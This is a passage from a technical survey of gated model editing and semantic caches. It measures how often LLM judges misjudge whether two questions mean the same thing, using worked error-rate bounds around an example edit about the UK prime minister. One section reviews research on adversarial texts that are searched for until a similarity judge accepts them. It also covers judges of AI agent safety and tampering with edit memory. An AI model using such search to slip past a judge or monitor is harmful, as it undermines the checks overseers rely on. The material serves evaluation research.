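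In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) show why no threshold may work. Language models often represent sentences as close together because they share words. For example, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" may be closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". For each of 500 edits, they tested whether an unrelated lookalike was closer to the edit than a true paraphrase was. It was closer in 11% of cases in Llama 2 7B and 46% in a much smaller model, T5-small. In these cases, any threshold loose enough to include the paraphrase also includes the lookalike. "Who is the Irish prime minister?" could easily be closer to our edit than "Who runs the government in London these days?"

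A very small ball excludes lookalikes but also misses paraphrases. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) reports that the radius in GRACE, an earlier editor, controls this tradeoff between memorizing and generalizing. When Rizwan and colleagues ran GRACE on Llama 2 7B, it left 99.7% of unrelated answers unchanged but gave the new answer to only 0.2% of paraphrases.

Their alternative, PENME, trains a small network to move paraphrases closer to the edit and push lookalikes away. In Llama 2 7B, the share of lookalikes closer to the edit than the paraphrase fell from 11% to zero. On 2,000 edits, PENME gave the new answer to 90.6% of paraphrases and left 86.9% of unrelated answers unchanged. In its main version, PENME returns a stored string whenever its gate accepts a question, so the guarantee by construction applies to its output. The trained network's distances define the region where an edit applies,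 and each edit has its own threshold.

A gate that does well in isolation can still fail inside a working model. Tested on its own, the learned gate in Li and colleagues' ALOE recognized 99.1% of the inputs it should accept, compared with 18.0% for raw activations. In the edited model, however, the gate failed to open for most rewordings. Tests of a gate should therefore include the complete system.

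Shared words cause problems for weight edits too. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weight edits disturbed unrelated prompts more when those prompts shared words with the edit. A judge that compares meanings should handle such prompts better than a distance measure, though it will still make mistakes.

### INLAY and the missing negatives

If most of the errors come from the gate, a better gate should improve an editor's scores. Singh built INLAY to measure by how much. INLAY leaves the model frozen and stores each edit as a row containing the question's embedding and the answer's tokens. Its gate accepts a question only if it is similar enough to a stored one, clearly closer to that one than to the next-best match, and about the same subject and relation. When the gate accepts, INLAY raises the scores of the stored tokens so that the model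 outputs them in order. Otherwise, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the frozen model's.

The test used 1,689 queries from three datasets, each in three formats: a clean statement of the new fact, a passage of text containing it, or facts extracted from such a passage. Singh ran all three actions on every query: reciting the stored answer, reasoning over the retrieved evidence, and rejecting the edit so that the frozen model answered alone. This showed which actions succeeded on each query, and therefore how well a router would do if it chose a successful action whenever there was one.

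The perfect router scored 78.74%, the same as a fixed rule that recited the stored answer where possible and otherwise reasoned over the evidence. Their scores matched to four decimal places in all nine combinations of dataset and format. Rejecting the edit succeeded on only 19 queries, and another action also succeeded on each of those. Rejection rarely succeeded because the questions are about altered facts and only the new answer counts as correct. When a gate rejects the edit, the frozen model gives the old answer, which is marked wrong.

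Singh removed the relevant edit from the memory for a random half of the sample to create queries for which rejection was right. The perfect router's advantage over the fixed rule rose from zero to 4.2 percentage points. The advantage was 7.85 points on queries whose edit was missing and 0.25 points on the others. Rejection was now the only successful action on 52 queries, about 3% of the total.

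This supports Singh's explanation, but the missing edits are an artificial substitute for the unrelated questions that real users ask. The 4.2 points are therefore not an estimate of what a good gate would gain in practice. The study also has a single author, used only one retrieval system, and had 63 queries per format in its smallest dataset.

Current benchmarks can measure some of the gate's decisions, so Singh's broader conclusion that they can't measure them at all goes too far. CounterFact also has prompts about neighboring subjects whose answers should stay the same, and INLAY scored only about 82% to 83% on these in the three larger models tested. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (Zhang and Huang, 2026) tested several gates on prompts to which no edit applied. On CounterFact, a gate based on embeddings had the best score for matching prompts to edits but rejected only 49.0% of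 the prompts to which no edit applied, while a small network that compared words rejected 98.5%. On the ZsRE benchmark, the embedding gate rejected 90.0%, and a rule that looked for the subject's name rejected none. A test in which the gate should accept every prompt can't show these differences.

Rejecting an edit can also be useful at some steps of a question that the edit affects. Some of Singh's questions required two or three facts, and usually only one of them had been edited. An early version of INLAY looked for a stored edit at every step and stopped when it found none. It answered 5.0% of the sample correctly. Letting the frozen model supply the unedited facts raised accuracy to 47.5%. For "Where was the UK prime minister born?", the gate should accept the step that identifies the prime minister and reject the step that looks up Burnham's birthplace, unless an edit covers that too.

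INLAY's gate had trouble rejecting anything. Raising its confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed none of its decisions, because the gate already scored wrong matches above 0.97. A score of 0.99 is weak evidence of a correct match if four unrelated edits score 0.98. Raising the threshold $\tau$ on an entailment judge could also change nothing, so an owner who raises it for safety should check that the new threshold rejects some wrong matches that the old one accepted.

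Singh then trained a small model to judge reliability mainly from the gap between the best match and its competitors. This improved accuracy by 15.9 points in two of the nine combinations, but the fixed rule did just as well. The gain came from undoing harm done by the original gate, not from better routing.

INLAY's gate did particularly badly on questions that shared the edit's subject but asked about something else, wrongly applying the edit to 96.7% of them. Adding the relation check lowered this to 66.7%. On RippleEdits, a benchmark that includes such questions, GPT-J-6B's score on facts that should stay the same fell from 17.0% unedited to 5.1% with INLAY. In our example, "When did the UK prime minister take office?" could get the answer "Andy Burnham".

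Singh therefore distinguishes locality by construction from correctness by construction. INLAY is local by construction because the output is unchanged whenever the gate rejects a question. It is not correct by construction, since if the gate wrongly accepts a question, INLAY returns the stored answer with no sign of the error. The guarantee over $R_J$ has the same limitation.

### Costs compared with changing the weights

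A weight edit usually doesn't slow a model's answers, but a gate has to run on every question. The delay can be small. With ten stored edits and the faster classifier, SERAC took 92 milliseconds on rejected questions, compared with 87 for the base model alone. Accepted questions took 31 milliseconds because the smaller second model answered them. In the fact-checking test, the slower classifier raised the time from 7 to 19 milliseconds.

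An entailment judge that checks both directions needs two runs per stored edit, so 1,000 edits require 2,000 runs per question. A similarity search that takes less compute can first select a few candidates, but this changes the region where edits apply. If the search misses the right edit, the judge never runs on that pair, and the guarantee over $R_J$ fails. The specification must then be limited to questions that pass both steps.

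Semantic caches, which reuse stored answers for similar questions, have the same problem. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes one for business data. Questions that differ only in the year often have a similarity above 0.95, so the cache uses similarity as a first filter and then checks details such as dates. The extra checks take about 20 milliseconds. In testing, the first filter wrongly rejected seven paraphrases. The cache only has to compute the answer again in such cases, but when a gate makes the same mistake, the user gets the outdated answer.

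Another way to save time is to run the judge after answering. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a cache called Krites. The user gets an answer as usual, and if a stored question was a near match, a language model checks in the background whether the stored answer would have been acceptable. If so, later users who ask the new question can get the stored answer. The judge tested in the paper agreed with people on 99 of 100 borderline pairs. But for a model edit, the first person to use a new wording would still get the old answer, "Keir Starmer", so the guarantee by construction would be lost.

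Some caches let the owner set an error limit, but what that limit means depends on what counts as an error. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested such a cache, which counted an error when the stored answer differed from the model's fresh one. Between 62% and 92% of the answers the cache served were wrong, because the model's own answers were often wrong. This check would work against the prime minister edit, since it would count the edited answer, "Andy Burnham", as an error whenever the old model said "Keir Starmer".

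A gated system also depends on a second model while the edit is in use. If the provider withdraws the judge, the edit stops working or its region changes. Anyone who copies the base model's weights without the gate gets the old answer. ALOE avoids this by building the gate into one of the model's layers, but the edit's region then depends on the model's internal states instead of a separate judge's verdicts. However, a separate gate can serve several models. Mitchell and colleagues used the same SERAC editor with base models of different sizes and got nearly identical results.

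Gates have their clearest advantage when an edit has to be revised or removed. INLAY stored each edit in 5 to 15 milliseconds, while most weight edits took several seconds or more, and removing an edit from INLAY only requires deleting a row. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026), each edit is a separate add-on to the model, and deleting the key that activates it restores the original behavior. Luo and colleagues present this as the first reversible editor, and Scialanga and colleagues list SERAC among the methods that can't simply undo one edit. Both claims are odd, because SERAC keeps its edits in a list, and deleting one shouldn't affect the rest.

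Undoing one weight edit among many is much harder. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to do this without access to the original model. In one test on GPT2-XL, their method reversed selected edits, but the resulting model agreed with the edited one on only 74% of the edits it was supposed to keep. An owner who still has the original weights could reapply the other edits to them, which is safer but takes longer.

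Easy changes also make tampering easier. Someone with access to INLAY's memory could replace "Andy Burnham" with any other name in milliseconds, and without a log, the change might go unnoticed. Singh recommends protecting the memory as carefully as the model's weights. The judge, its prompt and its threshold need the same protection, because changing any of them changes which questions get the stored answer.

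## How often judges are wrong about sameness of meaning

When a judge wrongly accepts a question, a gate that relies on it gives a wrong answer, and a proof over $R_J$ requires the edited model to give that wrong answer too. Two error rates measure how well $R_J$ matches the true scope $M$. The miss rate is the share of inputs in $M$ that the judge rejects, such as "Who's the PM of Britain atm?" The false-acceptance rate is the share of inputs outside $M$ that it accepts, such as "Who was the UK prime minister in 2025?" Most studies report only how often the judge agrees with people, which combines the two kinds of error and depends on which pairs the researchers chose.

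*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives enough detail to work out both rates for a related task. A language model compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers and marked each one correct or incorrect. Two of the paper's authors also graded the answers by hand.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

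The judge agreed with people in 88.3% of cases. People accepted 72.0% of the answers, and the judge rejected 15.0% of those (10.8% of all answers), which is its miss rate. It accepted 3.2% of the answers that people rejected (0.9% of all answers), which is its false-acceptance rate. Some of the misses were correct answers that left out detail. A paraphrase judge with these rates would exclude a fair number of rewordings from the guarantee but would seldom include a different question.

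Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two graders who accept answers at the same rates but independently, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_e$ is 55.3%, so kappa is 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two human graders had a kappa of 0.88 with each other.

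### Agreement on ordinary inputs

McCabe and colleagues compared how entailment judges and one human annotator grouped short answers by meaning. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions with several right answers, such as "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven", and kept 131. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times. The table gives the share of answer pairs on which each method agreed with the annotator about whether the two answers belonged in the same group.

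| Method | Answers with several meanings | Answers with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier, both directions | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini prompted for entailment, both directions | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embedding distance, five settings | 0.66–0.82 | 0.60–0.80 |

Every pair in the last column belongs together, so all the errors are misses. The prompted model wrongly separated a fifth of the pairs. The error rate would be lower for direct matching, because one misplaced answer in a group separates many pairs. If the judge puts 11 of 100 equivalent answers in a second group, it separates 11 × 89 = 979 of the 4,950 pairs, or 20%. A region built by comparing each input only with $x_e$ might then miss about 11% of rewordings.

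The entailment classifier did at least as well as the prompted model on these short answers, but much worse on whole sentences from dialogue. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) tested both kinds of judge on 400 hand-labeled items. The entailment approach was right on 85% of them and GPT-4 on 98%. GPT-4 is a much larger model than GPT-4o-mini, and it was asked directly whether two sentences were paraphrases, so either difference could explain the result.

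Size seems to matter less between judges of the same family. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) used a judge to decide whether two answers were equivalent, because equivalent answers such as "Poland" and "the early Polish state" can share no words. They compared versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters and found an average difference in accuracy of only 1.4%. The smaller model was usually stricter and tended to reject less obvious rewordings. "Who runs the government in London these days?" could be one of these, so a small average difference may still matter at the edge of the region an edit must cover. Saparina and Lapata adapted their prompt from earlier work that had found 98% agreement with people, but that figure is for the earlier judge.

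*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) also found that the judge's size had little effect. Its judges, versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, scored lists of five responses by how far the responses agreed in meaning. Two experts scored 100 of the lists and settled their differences by discussion. The judges gave the experts' exact score for 66% of the lists and came within one point for 91%. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.79. Exact agreement is hard to reach here because five responses make ten pairs, and one wrong verdict can change the score.

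All of these judges compared answers or statements. The closest evidence on questions comes from *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased benchmark questions and then judged whether each paraphrase asked for the same information as the original. An entailment classifier, run on the questions without converting them to statements, also had to assign entailment a probability of at least 0.75 in both directions.

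Five annotators then checked about 1,250 of the paraphrases for whether they "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the automatic verdict on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA and 96.9% from SimpleQA, two sets of factual questions. Agreement was lower for mathematics, at 94.6% on MATH-500 and 92.4% on GSM8K, perhaps because a word problem has more details to get wrong.

These percentages cover only the paraphrases that the filter kept, so they show that 2% to 8% of the accepted questions were wrong. The false-acceptance rate can't be calculated from these figures alone, because it also depends on how many bad paraphrases the filter rejected. If the generator preserves the meaning 95% of the time, a judge that accepts everything will score 95% on this test. The figures also don't measure the miss rate, because nobody checked the rejected paraphrases.

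A further experiment gives a rough idea of how often judges reject good paraphrases. For GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues kept only paraphrases that a second judge also accepted, which raised human agreement to about 97.7%. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30. With GPT-5.4-mini, it fell to 4.37, so that judge removed about 48 of every 100. People had accepted about 92 of every 100 in the original set, so if the annotated sample was typical, at least 40 of the 48 were good paraphrases. Two judges from the same company can evidently accept very different sets of paraphrases under the same definition of sameness.

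Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, later reported 96.9% to 98.0% agreement on 1,072 pairs from three of the four datasets. This is probably not independent support, because the first study had 460, 380 and 232 pairs from those datasets, which also add up to 1,072.

None of these studies reports a miss rate and a false-acceptance rate for a leading model of late 2026 on a standard paraphrase or entailment test. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary pairs, just as GPT-4 made fewer than the older classifiers. But a newer model may also be stricter or looser than the one it replaces, as the two second judges show, so an owner can't apply one judge's error rates to the next.

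### What happens when the instructions change

An accurate judge should give the same verdicts if somebody rewords its prompt without changing the meaning. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this for judges that score text. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each established prompt for people to review, then ran all five versions on five models. Most of the tasks involved judging the quality of dialogue, summaries or answers, not whether two texts are paraphrases.

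With the prompt fixed and almost no random sampling, repeated runs agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average in their table is 0.40, although the text of the paper gives 0.24. Ten people who scored examples under the same varied instructions reached 0.80. Two of the tasks are close to what a paraphrase judge does:

| Task | Average kappa | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|
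| Does the answer follow from the evidence? | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
| How much content do two texts share? | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |

The first task resembles entailment and was the most stable of all. The second was much less stable. Both used a five-point scale, and this kind of kappa lowers the figures by counting a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement. A yes-or-no verdict avoids that problem, though yes-or-no questions about dialogue quality were no more stable. Some of the instability may also be justified, because the paraphrased instructions may have changed slightly in meaning. Annotators gave the reworded prompts an average of only 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task.

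Combining verdicts from several prompt wordings made the scores more stable. Subasic and colleagues ran the extra prompts selectively and got 86% of the benefit of using all five at about twice the cost of using one. A specification could also combine verdicts, using a fixed set of prompts and a fixed voting rule, because the combination is still a single program that picks out a definite set of inputs.

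Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, made a stricter comparison. Their judges read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then ruled the behavior safe or unsafe. They rewrote the policies by changing the syntax, replacing words, or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved six aspects of the policy, including its scope and how much risk it allowed. The judges also ran three times on the original policy to measure how often their verdicts changed when the wording did not. The last column of the table gives the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite, minus this background rate.

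| Judge | Changed on identical reruns | Extra changes after rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Rewriting had no measurable effect beyond the background rate on GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale model. Its effect on GPT-5.4-mini was too small to distinguish from chance. The largest effects of a single kind of rewrite were 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, from changing the syntax, and 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from moving the exceptions. A paraphrase judge could have similar trouble with a prompt like "Ignore differences in detail, except dates", depending on where the exception appears.

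Inconsistency between identical reruns is a more direct problem for a specification. Weng and colleagues turned off random sampling, but two of the judges still gave inconsistent answers in more than 6% of comparisons. The rate is probably lower on ordinary cases, since many of those tested were deliberately ambiguous. Still, a commercial model accessed over the internet may not define a single region of inputs, which is another reason to use a judge that the owner can run with fixed software.

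Some verdicts changed even on clear cases, where people's strict and lenient labels matched. Of the changes under equivalent rewrites, between 18% and 43% happened on such cases. The figure for GPT-5.6-sol was 31%, which Weng and colleagues count against it. But rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than reruns did, so those changes may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

The judges did respond to real changes in the policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. By analogy, asking a judge "Could these questions be used interchangeably?" might produce a region of very different size from asking "Do these questions make the same core request?" Both studies concern scores and safety verdicts, so their percentages don't apply to paraphrase judges. An owner can measure the equivalent figure by rewording the judge's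 prompt and counting how many questions enter or leave $R_J$.

### Inputs selected to pass the judge

The pairs discussed so far came from benchmarks, dialogue and paraphrase generators. Judges do much worse on texts found by searching for ones they would accept. The best-documented cases come from research on fooling text classifiers. In this research, a program alters a text until the classifier changes its label, and an automatic similarity score is supposed to ensure the meaning stays the same.

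In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people whether the changes two such programs had made to texts preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The texts had all passed their programs' similarity checks, but the average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that the researchers considered the minimum for success. In one text, a film review, "riveting" had become "baffling".

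The better-rated program used a sentence encoder whose similarity scores correlated at 0.78 with human ratings on an ordinary benchmark. So the encoder judged typical pairs reasonably well, but it judged the pairs the search selected poorly. Morris and colleagues had to raise the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98 and the minimum word similarity to 0.9 to bring the ratings up to about 4. With these limits and a grammar check, the program's success rate on three datasets fell from 85–93% to 5–14%.

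Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) found in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* that human raters judged that up to 70% of the adversarial texts failed to preserve the original meaning. They attribute this to how the encoders that check similarity were trained. Learning to predict words from their surroundings places words with similar surroundings close together, and opposites often have similar surroundings, so "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" can receive similar embeddings.

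*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger gap for a competition entry. The entry's altered texts received automatic meaning scores of 0.68 to 0.86, where 1 means the same meaning, but people who checked the texts by hand found that only 11% preserved the original meaning. The competition rewarded high similarity scores, so the entrants had tuned their methods to raise the scores meant to detect changes in meaning.

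Lewoniewski and colleagues looked at individual changes to see what had gone wrong. About half introduced false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". Another quarter reversed the meaning by adding or removing a negation, and only about 15% fully preserved the meaning. They suggest that the scores were high because the automatic measure was less sensitive than people and because it averaged its scores over the sentences of a long text. If five of six sentences are unchanged and score 1, and the sixth has the opposite meaning and scores 0.2, the average is still 0.87. A long, chatty message could likewise score high even if its final question changed from "who is the prime minister?" to "who was the prime minister?"

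These similarity measures are much cruder than a current language model, which should distinguish a maid from an athlete, but any imperfect judge has the same problem. Its score reflects both the true similarity of two texts and some error. Keeping texts with high scores favors those whose errors are positive, and the more texts a search tries, the larger the errors it can find. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of questions that only resemble the edited one, and its errors are independent, a search that tries 100 such questions has an 87% chance of finding at least one that passes, since $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$.

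Testing an edit creates the same effect even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. Suppose the owner tests 10,000 genuine rewordings and 10,000 lookalikes, which are different questions with similar wording. The judge accepts 95% of the rewordings and 2% of the lookalikes. The edited model answers "Andy Burnham" to 99% of the accepted rewordings but only 10% of the accepted lookalikes.

| | Rewordings | Lookalikes | Share that are judge errors |
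|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge | 9,500 | 200 | 2% |
| Accepted, but the answer isn't Burnham | 95 | 180 | 65% |

The judge is wrong about only 2% of the questions it accepts, but these make up 65% of the edit's apparent failures. If a better edit works on 99.9% of the correctly accepted rewordings, the share rises to 95%, because there are fewer genuine failures. An error rate measured on ordinary questions is therefore a poor estimate of the share of judge errors in a list of counterexamples from a solver or a determined user.

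### When people disagree

All of these error rates treat human labels as the truth, but the researchers produced those labels in different ways. McCabe and colleagues used one annotator. Herel and colleagues averaged scores from five people on a scale of 1 to 4 and counted an average of 2.5 or more as the same meaning, so two texts can count as equivalent even if two of the five people strongly disagree.

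Suppose 70% of people think "Who leads the country?" means the same as the edited question, and the other 30% think it could refer to the King. A judge that labels the questions equivalent is correct by majority vote but disagrees with the other 30%. No single verdict, even from a larger model, can agree with more than 70% of people.

In the safety dataset that Weng and colleagues used, people labeled each case under both a strict and a lenient standard, and the two labels differed for about 10% of cases. A judge that matched every strict label would therefore be wrong about 10% of the time by the lenient standard. Judging safety is a different task from recognizing paraphrases, but people can disagree even more about sentence pairs, as the two who rated altered sentences for Casadio and colleagues did.

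Annotators' answers also depend on the question they are asked. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. By that standard, "Who is the UK prime minister?" and "Who was the UK prime minister?" are very similar. Rewording the instructions affects people too, though less than it affects models. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72.

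Other disagreements come from questions with more than one reading. "Who's the prime minister?" matches the edited question if the user is in London, but probably not if the user is in Toronto. Language models often give one reading without mentioning the others. Saparina and Lapata gave models ambiguous requests for information from a database and told them to list every reading with its answer. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 covered all the valid readings for only 16.0% of the requests, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task covered them all for 74.1%. A judge that considered only one reading would give a definite verdict on the prime minister question without knowing where the user was.

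Adding context to the specification, such as the user's country and the date, should settle many of these cases. For the rest, the owner has to choose whose labels count. For example, annotators might unanimously accept 60 of 100 test questions, unanimously reject 20 and split on the other 20. A judge that accepts only the 60 and the 20 disputed questions makes no mistakes if one annotator's approval is enough to put a question in $M$. If approval has to be unanimous, the judge has wrongly accepted 20 of the 40 questions outside $M$, a false-acceptance rate of 50%.

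## What the guarantee is worth once judge errors are counted

How much of a proof over $R_J$ still holds for the true scope $M$ depends on how often the judge errs, in which direction it errs, and how common the edited question is.

### One missed wording is enough

The owner can prove that the edited model gives the right output on every input in $R_J$, but would like to claim this for every input in $M$. The proof implies the claim only if

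$$M \subseteq R_J.$$

A same-meaning judge violates this condition even when it makes no mistakes, because $M$ also includes the true-or-false question about Starmer. The owner can narrow the claim to questions that mean the same as the edited one, and from here on $M$ contains only those questions. Even then, if the judge rejects a single rewording, the proof doesn't establish the claim, though the edited model may still answer that rewording correctly.

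High average accuracy does little to guarantee that the judge catches every rewording in $M$. Suppose it misses one rewording in 1,000, its errors are independent, and $M$ contains 10,000 rewordings. The chance that it misses none of them is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.0045%. Real errors cluster, which makes zero misses more likely. But because nobody can list all of $M$, no number of correct verdicts can establish that the condition holds, though a single miss refutes it.

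### A bound on the average failure rate

A claim about averages is easier to defend. Let $P(M)$ be the share of all queries that fall in $M$ and $P(J)$ the share that the judge accepts. Let $m$ be the miss rate and $e$ the edited model's failure rate on accepted queries. Each failure in $M$ is on a query that the judge either missed or accepted. Missed queries make up $m \cdot P(M)$ of the total, and failures on accepted queries make up at most $e \cdot P(J)$. Adding these and dividing by $P(M)$ gives

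$$P(\text{failure} \mid M) \;\le\; m + e\,\frac{P(J)}{P(M)}.$$

With a 5% miss rate, a 1% failure rate on accepted questions and $P(J) = P(M)$, the edit fails on at most 6% of the questions it should cover. A complete proof over $R_J$ would reduce $e$ to zero and lower the bound to 5%. Halving the judge's miss rate would lower the bound further than the proof would, to 3.5%.

The bound is pessimistic because it counts every missed question as a failure. If the edit carried over to 80% of them, the failure rate would be at most 2%. The pessimism is justified for a gate because the old model answers every question the gate misses.

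All the quantities have to be measured on queries from the same source, so an owner can't add a failure rate measured on a generator's paraphrases to a miss rate measured on users' questions. As with the earlier sampling bound, 300 correct answers in a row put $e$ below 1% with 95% confidence, and 59 in-scope questions without a miss put $m$ below 5%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the 6% total holds with only 90% confidence. To be 95% confident in the total, the owner needs about 370 correct answers in a row and 72 in-scope questions without a miss.

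### When the edited question is rare

The miss rate does not measure errors on queries outside $M$, which usually far outnumber those inside it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 queries are in scope, the miss rate is 5% and the false-acceptance rate is 1%.

| | In $M$ | Not in $M$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 95 | 99 | 194 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 9,801 | 9,806 |

The specification requires the edited answer for 194 queries, and 99 of them should not get it. An ordinary weight edit might have left some of those 99 answers unchanged, but an edit with a proof over $R_J$ is certain to get all 99 wrong. The ratio $P(J)/P(M)$ is now 1.94, so the bound on failures within $M$ also rises, from 6% to 6.94%.

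The judge's overall accuracy is misleading. It is right on 98.96% of the queries, but a judge that rejected every query would be right on 99%.

False positives also make up a large share of detections in checks for other rare events. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models as citation checkers. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4.0% of the citations GPT-5.1 flags are actually bad. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of items break a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. In the prime minister example, the false-acceptance rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.11% for nine in ten edited answers to go to inputs the edit should cover.

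A rate of 1% over all other queries is probably too high for a good current judge, since most of those queries would be about unrelated topics such as recipes, code or homework. If 200 of the 9,900 concern British politics, and the judge accepts 2% of those and none of the rest, it falsely accepts only four. A rate measured on lookalikes therefore can't be applied to all traffic. But the edited question may also be much rarer than one query in 100. If it is one in 10,000, a single false acceptance per 10,000 queries makes about half the edited answers wrong.

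### Moving the threshold

If the judge falsely accepts too many queries, the owner can raise its threshold $\tau$, but the judge will then miss more queries that are in scope. The error rates in this table are invented, and 100 of the 10,000 queries are again in scope.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-acceptance rate | Missed | Wrongly accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1% | 5% | 1 | 495 | 496 |
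| Middle | 5% | 1% | 5 | 99 | 104 |
| Strict | 20% | 0.1% | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The strict threshold makes the fewest errors because so few queries are in scope. If half the queries were in scope, it would make 1,005 errors, and the other two thresholds would make 300 each. The best setting therefore depends on how often people ask the edited question, which the judge's developer may not know. One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. A miss leaves the user with the outdated answer they would have received without the edit, whereas a false acceptance can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

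Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, measured the tradeoff between reuse and wrong answers in semantic caches. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.97 to 0.98 and then 0.99 cut the share of chat prompts that got a stored answer from 65.6% to 51.5% and 32.3%. The highest wrong-answer rate in any of their query collections fell from about 5.2% to 4.0% and 2.6%. The strictest threshold therefore halved reuse on chat prompts but still left the error rate above 1% in at least one collection.

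If a lookalike scores at least as high as a paraphrase, no threshold can admit the paraphrase and exclude the lookalike, as *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) also points out. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) found a small overlap of this kind between its gate's scores for paraphrases and for unrelated queries. Beyond a certain point, loosening the threshold admitted more unrelated queries but no more paraphrases.

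### Measuring the judge with human labels

The owner needs the judge's error rates to use any of these formulas, and measuring them requires human labels. If people label $n$ independent questions as in scope and the judge accepts all of them, the miss rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for the edit's failures. Certifying a miss rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 in-scope labels with no misses. Three misses among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.26%.

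Finding those questions may require labeling far more than 3,000 queries. If 1% of user queries are in scope, a random sample needs about 300,000 queries to include 3,000 that are in scope. Labeling only the queries that the judge accepts would be much quicker, but it would leave out every in-scope query that the judge wrongly rejects. Asking people to write rewordings also saves effort, but the miss rate then applies to their rewordings rather than to what users type. The false-acceptance rate is easier to measure, because nearly every random query is out of scope.

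With both rates, the owner can estimate how many queries are really in scope. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, which dates from 1978. If $a$ is the false-acceptance rate, accepted queries consist of correct and false acceptances, so

$$P(J) = (1-m)\,P(M) + a\,\big(1-P(M)\big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(M) = \frac{P(J) - a}{1 - m - a}.$$

In the earlier example, the judge accepts 1.94% of queries. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 0.94 recovers the true share of 1%. This gives the $P(M)$ used in the failure bound, but it does not show which 99 acceptances are false, so the region and the proof do not change.

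When few queries are in scope, a small change in the judge's false-acceptance rate can change the estimate a lot. If that rate were 1.2% instead of 1%, the same 1.94% acceptance rate would imply that only 0.79% of queries were in scope. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. Against human labels, the judge accepted 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 others. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-acceptance rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. If such a judge accepted 5% of the pairs in a large collection, the true share of similar pairs could be anything from zero to about 5%.

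That study then used the judge on 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviews, although the labeled set had none of those. It calls the transfer of error rates a "plausible but untested assumption". *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which such a transfer failed. When one judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, the denominator $1 - m - a$ was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. Dividing by 0.18 magnifies any error in the numerator more than fivefold. Using one model's calibration for both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. An owner with many edits may be tempted to do the same, for example by reusing labels from the prime minister edit for an edit about drug doses.

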